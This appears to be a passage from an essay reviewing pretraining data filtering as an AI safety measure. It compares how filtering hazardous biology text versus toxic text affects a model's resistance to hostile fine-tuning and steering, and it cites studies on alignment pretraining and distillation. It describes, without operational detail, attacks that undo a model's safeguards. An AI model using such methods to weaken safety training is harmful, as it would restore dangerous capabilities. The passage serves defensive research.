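O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results differ because one concerns knowledge and the other a tendency. Hazardous biology is precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Toxicity needs no special knowledge, since a model can be abusive with words it learned from polite text. They also tested another group's models, trained on data with harmful and toxic text filtered out, and these weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

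Rathi and Radford's explanation for the refusals fits with this. A model only needs to detect unfamiliar words to refuse medical questions, but recognising toxicity requires it to distinguish between uses of familiar words. Their filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

The distinction is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differ in their models and measures of success. A direct test would train four versions of one model, with toxic text kept or removed and hazardous biology text kept or removed, then apply the same steering, prompts and hostile fine-tuning to each. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should protect against hazardous biology but do little against toxicity.

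For tendencies, a developer can also add good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding positive text about AI to the training data accounted for most of the improvement in a model's behaviour, and removing negative text added little. Developers can also combine filtering with distillation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered its pre-training data, mainly to remove sexual content and personal information, and later distilled it from two teachers, one trained for capability and one for safety.

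By this distinction, "eat coal" is a tendency. A model needs "eat" for the player's lunch and "coal" for the furnace, so it could still type the command even if every record of a player eating coal were deleted. Keeping those records with a "bad" label, as in control-token training, would at least show the model what to avoid. By contrast, if no transcript contained a secret password that blows up the building, the model would have almost no chance of typing it unless a player put it in the prompt.
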